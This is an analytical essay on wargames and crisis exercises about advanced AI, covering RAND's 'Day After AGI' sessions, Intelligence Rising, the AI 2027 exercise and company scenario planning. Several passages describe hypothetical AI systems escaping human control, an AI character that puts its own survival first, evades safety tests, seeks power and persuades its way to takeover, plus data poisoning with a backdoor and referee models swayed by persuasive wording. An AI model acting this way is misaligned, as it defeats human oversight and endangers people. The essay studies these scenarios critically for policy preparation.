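For teaching officials, an AI model may be more useful as an opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game on the defense of the Arctic in which an AI played Russia against people from NATO countries. The designers gave the AI a weighted model of Russia's priorities, institutions and limits on escalation, but did not script its moves. Those moves could surprise the human players, but they still reflected the designers' idea of Russia.

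### Language models as referees

AI models have also begun to do some of the referee's work, which is slow and often keeps players waiting. The US Air Force has used AI to cut adjudication from hours to minutes, according to Small Wars Journal. A few seminars at the Army War College tried language models for the same purpose in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026).

Epstein tested how consistent such referees are. He took 378 actions from an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. He kept the original dice rolls and had AI judges decide again whether each action succeeded. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, a bonus of 2 raised the roll to 12, enough to beat a target of 9. An AI judge that could choose its own target set it at 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

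When Epstein ran the same judge twice, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed if the judge had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 percent changed if it set the number itself. The total number of successes barely changed because outcomes shifted in both directions, so an organizer who checked only the success rate would have missed that different players were winning. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed with every repeat.

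The test did not show which rulings were right, and it did not include human referees, who may be no more consistent. Players may also be able to talk an AI referee into a favorable ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees of a horror role-playing game and found them clearly vulnerable to persuasive wording, especially arguments that sounded logical but were not. This could matter in policy games too, because senior officials are practiced at making weak plans sound reasonable.

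Organizers can rerun an AI referee, unlike a retired general. Before writing the report, they can replay the same moves under several referees and leave out any lesson that doesn't hold under all of them.

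## Crisis exercises on advanced AI for government officials

The organizers of RAND's crisis exercises on advanced AI write the whole scenario in advance, so there is little need for a referee. The players advise the president on a disaster, hear that it has become worse, and advise again, but their first answer does not affect what they hear next. By the academic definition, this makes them tabletop exercises, not wargames. The exercises are good at showing what officials would want to know, and which plans they would want ready, in a crisis that nobody has experienced. The organizers have published very little about whether officials leave with different views.

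### The "Day After" method

RAND developed its method, "The Day After", for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union had just broken up and more countries seemed likely to get nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes three steps. Groups of six to 12 people acted as the president's advisers, first on "the day of" some change in a nuclear crisis, and then on "the day after", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the day before" and discussed what the United States could do now to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Each group wrote a decision memo to the president at every step.

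The four scenarios covered the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. 239 people played at least once. They came from the Pentagon, Congress, the intelligence agencies, think tanks and the press. RAND supplied 39 of them, more than any other group.

RAND chose the format to survey what Washington's policy experts thought. The team considered reviewing the published literature, but that would have covered only people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, and the answers would have depended on the wording. The team also rejected two-sided games, in which a second group would play the new nuclear power, because each game might unfold differently and be hard to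 compare with the others. These reasons make sense for mapping opinion, but a questionnaire could also have recorded players' views before and after the game, and a live opponent could have surprised them.

The players favored military action in the Middle East and Korea, where they thought American interests were at stake, and preferred to stay out of the other two crises. Many argued that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the United States safer, since conventional forces could do most of what was needed. They based this argument partly on the 1991 Gulf War, so some of them probably held it before the exercise. Millot and colleagues told the Air Force, which had paid for the study, that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions that players wanted. That may be right, but it was also a conclusion that favored the sponsor. The researchers did not claim that their findings were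 statistically meaningful, only that they had found the main schools of thought.

In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND to use the same method on cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that more than 170 people from government, the military, industry and research took part. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran tries to dominate the Persian Gulf while attackers sabotage computer systems in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The designers also considered crises involving China, Russia and Mexico, but chose the Gulf partly because senior players would find it familiar and credible.

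This study contains some evidence that players' views changed. The organizers drew up a scale of opinions about the cyber threat, from "not a problem" to "couldn't be worse". They found no strong agreement on how serious the threat was, but the great majority of groups came to see it as more serious during play. Many players had little experience with the subject, so they had room to learn.

However, the organizers judged this shift by watching the groups, and they had gone through the same shift themselves while working on the problem. They also admit that they deliberately packed the most serious threats they had found into one short period. Like the tilted game in the Bayes example, such a scenario would alarm most newcomers whether or not the real danger was grave.

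The designers also changed the scenario between runs. In early versions, Iran moved troops into the Saudi city of Dhahran, and many groups recommended major military action. The designers then toned down Iran's military moves, made the attackers harder to identify and added a stronger antiwar movement in the United States. After these changes, many groups found it much harder to recommend anything decisive. Because the players and several features of the scenario changed at once, it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from uncertainty about who the attackers were.

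One of the study's main recommendations began with the exercise's designers, who included the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", meaning the systems, rules and incentives needed to keep the country running through a serious attack. Players found the idea very attractive but were unsure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues recommended a feasibility study. The players' approval shows that the idea appealed to senior people, but not that playing the exercise led them to it.

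### A two-hour session on a rogue AI

RAND has since adapted the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Its "Day After AGI" exercises run on a platform called Infinite Potential, which is also the title of the reports on them. RAND argues that AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through policies made in advance. It says policy will probably develop through crises, but officials can prepare for those. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation from its 10 to 16 players, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

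*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares recommendations for the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it.

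The session starts with a briefing from an expert, whom players can question. In the scenario, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attacks have killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible.

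The facilitator then asks the players to discuss what the attack means for national security and who is likely to be behind it. Next, they consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, including military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems. The first turn ends with their advice to the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. The expert reports that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun to take control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players discuss their objectives and options again and make a new recommendation. The facilitator also asks them to evaluate their first one. Some groups then discuss what could have prevented the crisis. This "day before" step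 was compulsory in the original method.

Looking back at players' choices may not reveal who changed their mind. A player who wanted to confront China in the first turn and cooperate with it in the second has mostly responded to a new fact in the scenario. That player's view of the real China, or of how likely AI agents are to escape human control, may be the same as it was before the exercise.

The evidence from each session is a notetaker's record of the issues players discuss, the capabilities they want and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they think the government needs. Notetakers also record needs that players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the session then compare notes from several runs and decide which judgments mattered most. Smith and colleagues describe no survey of players' beliefs before or after the exercise.

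### Who wanted what in Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and adjusted it slightly between runs. Officials were a minority of the 50 players.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

The third run had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and only one current or former official. Smith and colleagues include this group when they report what players in all four runs wanted. The fourth run, with 11 officials and no analysts, is a better guide to how a real committee might behave. RAND also looked for officials who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so many of them probably already had opinions about the danger.

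The main finding is that the players' advice depended on who they thought had carried out the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players wanted the government to become much faster at tracing such attacks.

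The scenario made this finding almost certain. Its first turn hides the attacker and offers options that make sense only against particular attackers, so any competent group would ask who did it. Players in the 1995 cyber exercise had also complained that intelligence agencies could not tell them who was behind the worst incidents. Officials may well need attribution, but the players' request for it is weak evidence that they do. How the players would treat China in each case is more informative, because the designers had not decided that for them.

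Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They pointed out that private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these machines. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. In the two runs that went back to the time before the crisis, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

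The players in the 1995 cyber exercise broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defense. The 2025 players were dealing with software that spread by itself and controlled robots, which makes a shutdown look more attractive, so their different responses are not evidence that officials changed their minds over thirty years.

Some disagreements among players are useful because the scenario did not dictate them. In two runs, players argued about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots. Supporters compared this to civil defense, while opponents feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed. Players did not reach agreement in either run. Suggestions for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in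 all four runs thought a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI would help if the two governments set it up beforehand.

People outside the exercise can check some of what players report, such as whether the government lacks a plan for shutting down compromised robots. Such a plan may exist even if a player has never heard of it, but it would be of little use in the first hours of a crisis if senior officials didn't know about it.

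The exercise cannot show how likely a robot insurgency is, because its designers wrote the AI's escape into the scenario. Smith and colleagues say they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because people often describe the potential harm as very large. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from donors known for their concern about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

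### Racing China, and an AI-designed virus

RAND has also published findings from six runs each of Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, and ten runs of Viral Uplift.

In Two Moonshots, players first hear that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support. The players needed to judge whether either technical claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check. They often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and also discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

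*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players disagreed about whether to race China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored slowing China down or speeding the United States up. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

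Players who received the same briefing made opposite recommendations, which suggests that much of their advice reflected views they already held. The exercise would then have confirmed those views, although some players may have formed their view of AGI during the two hours. Predd and colleagues' summary does not compare players' opinions before and after the exercise. An official could still have learned something without changing position. The disagreement depends heavily on whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage, and an official who arrived thinking the other side was naive or reckless might have left knowing that this factual question divided them.

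The Viral Uplift exercise had 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and about how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

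The 119 players' first priority for spending was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help against any outbreak, whether the virus came from an AI, a laboratory accident or an animal, so players could support it without settling their argument about AI. Public health experts have wanted it for decades, and Shenk and colleagues do not say in their summary whether the players would have ranked it lower before the exercise.

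### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to organize a similar exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), published in July, reports the findings. Each country had one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. All the players were officials, unlike in most runs of Robot Insurgency.

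In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded FlowGPT's developer and promoted it as a national champion. This gives the cabinet some power over the company, but acting against it would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, that power is of little use because a competitor releases the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can then download and run.

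The second turn is good teaching, because an official who had planned to manage AI risk by pressuring a few companies would see that plan fail within the hour. Shamir and colleagues' summary covers the officials' discussions and priorities but doesn't record their beliefs before and after the exercise, so it is unknown whether any of them had relied on such a plan or gave it up afterwards.

The most convincing finding comes from how the officials behaved during the exercise. They spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding, and they concluded that governments should agree in advance on thresholds for a national crisis. A real cabinet without such thresholds might well have the same delay.

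Other findings depend more on how the exercise was designed. The officials wanted governments to have independent experts who could evaluate AI models, but the designers had given them only the developer's own risk assessment to rely on. They also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. Since all the players belonged to one cabinet, this view probably came from the scenario or their jobs rather than from negotiating in the exercise.

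Officials also saw the imagined crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements. Some of them may therefore have already wanted these improvements but lacked the means to make them, much as Andropov reportedly wanted to leave Afghanistan. If so, they were the wrong people to persuade of the danger, and the finance ministry might have been a better audience.

### Exercises by other governments

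Earlier government exercises were closer to ordinary cybersecurity practice. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran its first tabletop exercise on an AI incident, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from American and foreign government offices and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part in the four-hour exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA kept the scenario secret, but an official said it dealt with "threats we are seeing now" and with how government and industry could share information about them.

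Participants there could learn things similar to what Carter learned from his launch drill. They could find out whom to call at another organization and whether the information reached the right people without having to form an opinion about AGI, and they could check the answers the next morning.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also sought to promote cooperation through the crisis exercise it prepared for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, on 11 February 2025. The facilitators' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes attackers who get into an AI system, poison its training data and later trigger a hidden backdoor. The attackers make their preparations before play begins. Opportunistic criminals then attack a company called Novatrade Capital, and a state-sponsored attacker targets an airport. The briefing contains no results because ANSSI wrote it before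 the exercise.

In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants considered possible futures for AI and their consequences for security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary, but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and might arrive soon. A day of discussion can reveal which futures a government has no plan for, but it isn't evidence that any of them has become more likely.

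NATO has run an exercise at JATEC, its training and analysis center in Poland, in which allied teams, some in Poland and others in their home countries, responded to a crisis. They struggled to coordinate across time zones. One observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). This is again evidence of how teams behave rather than what they believe about AI. The think tank concludes that they need more practice under these conditions, which is reasonable, though a single exercise cannot show whether practice would help.

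None of these four organizers is known to have published participants' opinions from before and after the exercise. This hardly matters for the American and French exercises, whose purpose was to practice working together. It matters more for the Canadian one, which was meant to get governments to take certain futures more seriously. Comparing the officials' opinions before and after would have shown whether it had that effect on them.

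### What RAND says people learn

By October 2025 RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of its AGI center. At two hours each, that works out to 13 or 14 players per session. The center now claims "hundreds of immersive simulations" on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise cover 26 runs in total, so most of the program has no comparably detailed public account.

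For RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and published research to study how businesses and civil society could reduce risks from AI. This guards against relying too much on what a few players said, but makes it harder to tell what the exercises added.

RAND says on its website that the games help players "refine their crisis-response decisionmaking" and become better prepared for a world with advanced AI. Girven's claims are mostly about what researchers learn. He calls the sessions a growing body of evidence on how people reason under deep uncertainty, and says they reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates".

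The claim about decision quality is hard to support with notes from these meetings. Testing it would require a standard for a good decision and a comparison of groups facing faster and slower change. Smith and colleagues provide neither for Robot Insurgency. They make more modest claims, which the notes support better. They say the exercises bring out issues, capabilities and plans that deserve further study, and that they will look for the best policies only after many more runs.

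Exercises could make players better at handling a crisis without changing what they believe about AI. Someone who has spent two hours playing secretary of state in a simulated disaster may ask better questions in a real one. Researchers could test this by putting past players and a comparison group through a new scenario. Asking players whether they found the session useful would not be enough, since people often enjoy the role-playing whether or not they learn from it.

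The future runs of Robot Insurgency that RAND plans would produce stronger evidence about its recommendations. In some of them, players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or may find that the government has already protected critical infrastructure. If these players give much the same advice as those in the first four runs, the capability that the earlier players asked for may matter less than they thought. Randomly assigning groups to play with or without the capability, as in the cyber-nuclear game, would strengthen the comparison.

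The team may also give players finished playbooks and ask them to find faults. If officials from the earlier runs were invited back, this would also test whether they learn from the exercise. An official who had demanded a shutdown plan in 2025 might read a real one, see which hospitals would lose power, and decide against it. The notetakers would then have a record of both opinions and of the page that changed the official's mind.

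## Strategy games about an AI race, and exercises inside AI companies

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, players' decisions change what happens next, unlike in RAND's exercises. This makes it a wargame by the academic definition, although its designers call it a tabletop exercise. Players can surprise one another and the people running the game. But someone has to decide what each move leads to, and nobody has seen such a race end, so the results depend heavily on what the designers expect.

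### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a free-form version of the AI race game in July 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version, and an online version followed in spring 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules and reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

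Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Most games had eight to 12 players, and the average length was four to five hours.

On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which it can word however it likes, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. With only two actions, every team has to neglect something. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all four commit to them before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together.

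Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. "Radically transformative AI" is at the top, and the designers compare its effect on society to that of farming or the steam engine. New products developed along the way cause "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment. If players ignore these, a score for global stability falls. In one example, it drops from seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth turn.

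The facilitator judges how each policy action turns out, with help from dice and from scores for each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. If China tries to steal research from Alphabet, for instance, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a dice roll. If the United States tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator adds hurdles that represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. After two governments sign an AI treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll helps decide whether the system is safe. Facilitators differed in how they handled this step.

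TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later, when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. Gruetzemacher told the players that disaster was only a matter of time and that they might have a chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. One team deployed a system without knowing whether it was safe, and the system escaped human control and used new nanotechnology to wipe out humanity.

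We learn more from the players' refusal to cooperate than from the extinction, because they kept racing after the moderator urged them not to. The extinction followed from the rules and Gruetzemacher's narration. As TIME points out, the people behind the game believe very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they built this belief into the rules. Gruetzemacher said he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". This is a reasonable aim for a teaching game, but players who left with that sense had mostly absorbed the designers' view.

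### Forty-three games from memory

The 2024 study relies on what three facilitators remember. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter. Before the study, a fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The three separately listed what they had learned, then sorted the lists as a group. Their statements about what happened in "most games" are estimates, and games that ended in nuclear war are easier to remember than those that ended in compromise.

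Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study. The facilitators traded lessons throughout the four years, so their memories are not independent, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The players tended to be young, educated, well-off Europeans and North Americans. The game also gave start-ups hardly any role, although the facilitators say that small companies were building many of the best AI products.

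Few of the players seem to have been serving officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. Of the other 38, 22 were for courses, students and academic groups. Think tanks and other nonprofits arranged seven, AI companies four, and insurers two. The study lists the remaining three only as "other". In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. These players could make realistic moves, but many had probably accepted the game's main message before playing.

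Officials have played out a similar race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began planning for the possible arrival of AGI. Representatives of the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce and other offices met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. He became more worried about AI during his time in office, but he did not say the exercises were the reason.

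Several of the patterns that the facilitators remember follow at least partly from the rules.

| What the facilitators remember | What in the design favored it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate them | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| China nationalized its AI companies more easily than the United States did | The American team had to pass extra checks |
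| Elections disrupted American strategy | The American team faced an election every two turns, which dice helped decide |
| Global stability fell | Concerns that nobody dealt with lowered the score |
| No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI for safety reasons | No rule required deployment, but the victory conditions rewarded winning the race |

The study's most striking result is in the last row. No team that had built such a system chose to delay, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew and cared about AI safety. This suggests that competition can push even worried people into taking a risk they understand. But teams often reached this point on the final turn, when it was too late to benefit from waiting. The last round of the nuclear game SIGNAL had the same problem. In some games, players agreed to pause before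 anyone had built the most advanced systems, and the facilitators remember that those games often went better.

The facilitators' views changed too. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war, because the side that was behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, partly because the teams playing China tended to take safety seriously and were at least as careful as the American teams.

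This is a rare first-hand account of people changing their minds through a game and explaining which moments did it, but the evidence behind the change is weak. The players, who were mostly European and American, made up the Chinese government's behavior, and the facilitators observed that they were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The games therefore show how people interested in AI safety imagine Beijing. The three facilitators also lived through the release of ChatGPT and the boom that followed, which could have made them more worried about a race regardless of the games.

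Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the game can greatly change players' beliefs. They recall players who became humbler about their plans, saw the reasons behind other actors' choices, and came to treat very large changes from AI as a real possibility. They describe these as impressions from conversations during and right after play. They also noticed that players mostly discussed privacy, disinformation and bias in early turns, and catastrophe in later ones. That shift is poor evidence of learning, since the technology tree gives players more dangerous AI to talk about as the game goes on.

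One assumption built into the game has held up well. In 2019 and 2020 the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. By 2024, to their chagrin, the exaggerated pace had proved closer to reality than their actual forecast. Players who took the faster pace seriously were better prepared than the designers could have expected, although nobody could have known this from the game at the time.

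### An afternoon as a rogue AI

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity. The project also runs an exercise in which people play through similar events and reach their own ending.

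Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part over an afternoon. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Other sessions have had players for China, Europe and the heads of AI companies. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a facilitator from the project kept AI progress to the pace of AI 2027.

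Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the designers believe nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the values its makers intend. The AI can end up with good aims, bad ones or a mixture. Adler's character was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

The dice make this exercise fairer than one in which the AI always turns against people, because the players can't know beforehand how dangerous it is. But the designers still decide which values are on the list and how likely each one is. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A human player may therefore make the AI look too weak. The facilitator may also make it look too strong by granting it abilities that no real system will have.

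Adler says in the title of his account that the session changed how he thinks about AI risk. It probably gave him a clearer picture of how a misaligned AI might act among competing governments and companies. It is unlikely to have converted him to the designers' view about values, since he had worked on AI safety and shares that view.

The project has run the exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, according to SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a recruiting post, says reviews have been positive and people found the exercise useful for working out how AI might develop. The project hopes an online version will eventually reach millions of players, with language models in the other roles. Language models have tended to escalate in other wargames, which could affect how the online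 game ends.

The best argument for the exercise comes from AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which recommends testing any proposal by writing down, step by step, what would happen if a government adopted it. Many proposals work only if some important actor ignores its own interests. In an exercise, the person playing each actor looks after that actor's interests and will notice an opening that the proposal's author missed.

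The essay gives an example from the project's own planning. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its staff realized that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance. Much of this technology did not exist, a claim outsiders can check. The staff added a crash program to develop it, and moved it up their list of real policy priorities.

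The same essay warns that writers can become more confident without noticing the parts they skipped, and that people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The staff say the biggest risk may be anchoring on a single scenario. They write several scenarios to counter this, but an official who attends once will see only one. A reader also objected in the comments that real leaders, President Trump in particular, often act on ego or whim rather than in their country's interests. If so, a player who follows the incentives of a role would be a poor guide to what such a leader would do.

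A game that assumes the pace of AI 2027 gives governments less time to react than Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks most likely. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he saw about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

### When the cautious government changes

One participant has compared two sessions of the exercise in which different governments were cautious. In the first, the American administration was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second session, which the AIs won easily, China was the worried and competent government, and it found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

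The participant attributed the reversal to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so in the first session China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose Washington and would not back it. In the second session, the cautious China could make no such threat. Even if it put all its effort into safety and catching up on computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk.

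An official who thought either superpower could start a pause would have learned something from this. The official could test the lesson without playing again, by finding out how much of the world's computing power each country controls and asking diplomats whether a country like Brazil would really be afraid to side with China.

The endings are weaker evidence because the participant played each version only once, and the AI may have had different values in the two sessions. In the second, it sought power within some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided. A luckier draw of values might have saved the humans. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have been more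 aggressive.

The AIs also won by persuasion. Once they were capable enough, every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs used each quarrel among the humans to advance their own goals. The participant was not sure real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. If they are not, the AIs' easy victory was largely the result of a generous ruling and, as in the Bayes example, should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

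In *No Man's Land*, a game built by the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, players weigh safety research against better technology, and competition against cooperation, "as America seeks to secure its military and economic dominance". The trade-offs are much the same as in Intelligence Rising. But a player who doubts that the United States should seek dominance has to dispute the game's premise, just as one who expects slow progress has to dispute the premise of the AI Futures Project's exercise.

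### AI companies prepare for the day after

Some of the companies that these games portray now hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off access to banks or the internet, or even to power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

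OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi gives no rules, roles or results, so it is unclear whether participants' decisions change what happens next in these exercises or whether they simply talk.

The planners expected Democrats to do well in the midterm elections and then to move quickly against AI after a disaster. They also foresaw obstacles, because many members of Congress know little about AI, much of the economy depends on building data centers, and nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. A law requiring a kill switch for advanced systems has support in both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, as did the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency.

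According to Curi, the preparations focus mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the laws that leaders will turn to after the first catastrophe. Curi does not describe the members of Congress as playing a game themselves, so for them this is closer to a war-plan briefing. Unlike the officers who briefed Kennedy, the companies stand to gain or lose money from what their listeners decide.

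### The objection from thirty years of cyber policy

Sean Lawson, a scholar who has long studied how people talk about cyberwar, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that the AI companies are repeating a script that American cyber policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it first. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people are worried about it.

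Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" from the 1983 television film, through RAND's exercises of the 1990s, to the AI companies. A long series of imagined cyber disasters came in between, including Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. Some were secret exercises, some were on live television, and some were little more than advertisements for security companies. Lawson thinks the AI companies' exercises can also serve as sophisticated marketing aimed at Congress. He adds that appeals to fear often backfire and leave nobody better off.

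Lawson's best evidence comes from comparing a scenario with later events, which is rarely possible in this field. RAND's cyber exercises in the 1990s featured devastating attacks by Iran. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

This is a good reason to distrust the size of an imagined disaster, but it doesn't show that the AI companies are wrong. Only one scenario failed to come true, and RAND offered it as something to prepare for rather than as a forecast. A company can also profit from an accurate warning, so Lawson's point about motive is a reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't stand to gain. The companies forecast a major event by October 2027, and anyone can check then whether it has happened.

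Lawson doesn't want people to stop planning. He quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and he grants that some exercises are more serious than telling ghost stories.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, makes a more practical case for rehearsing. The American government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter thinks it should require the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate what an attack would cost without believing that one is coming. Others can then dispute the estimate line by line, which is harder to do with a feeling of urgency.

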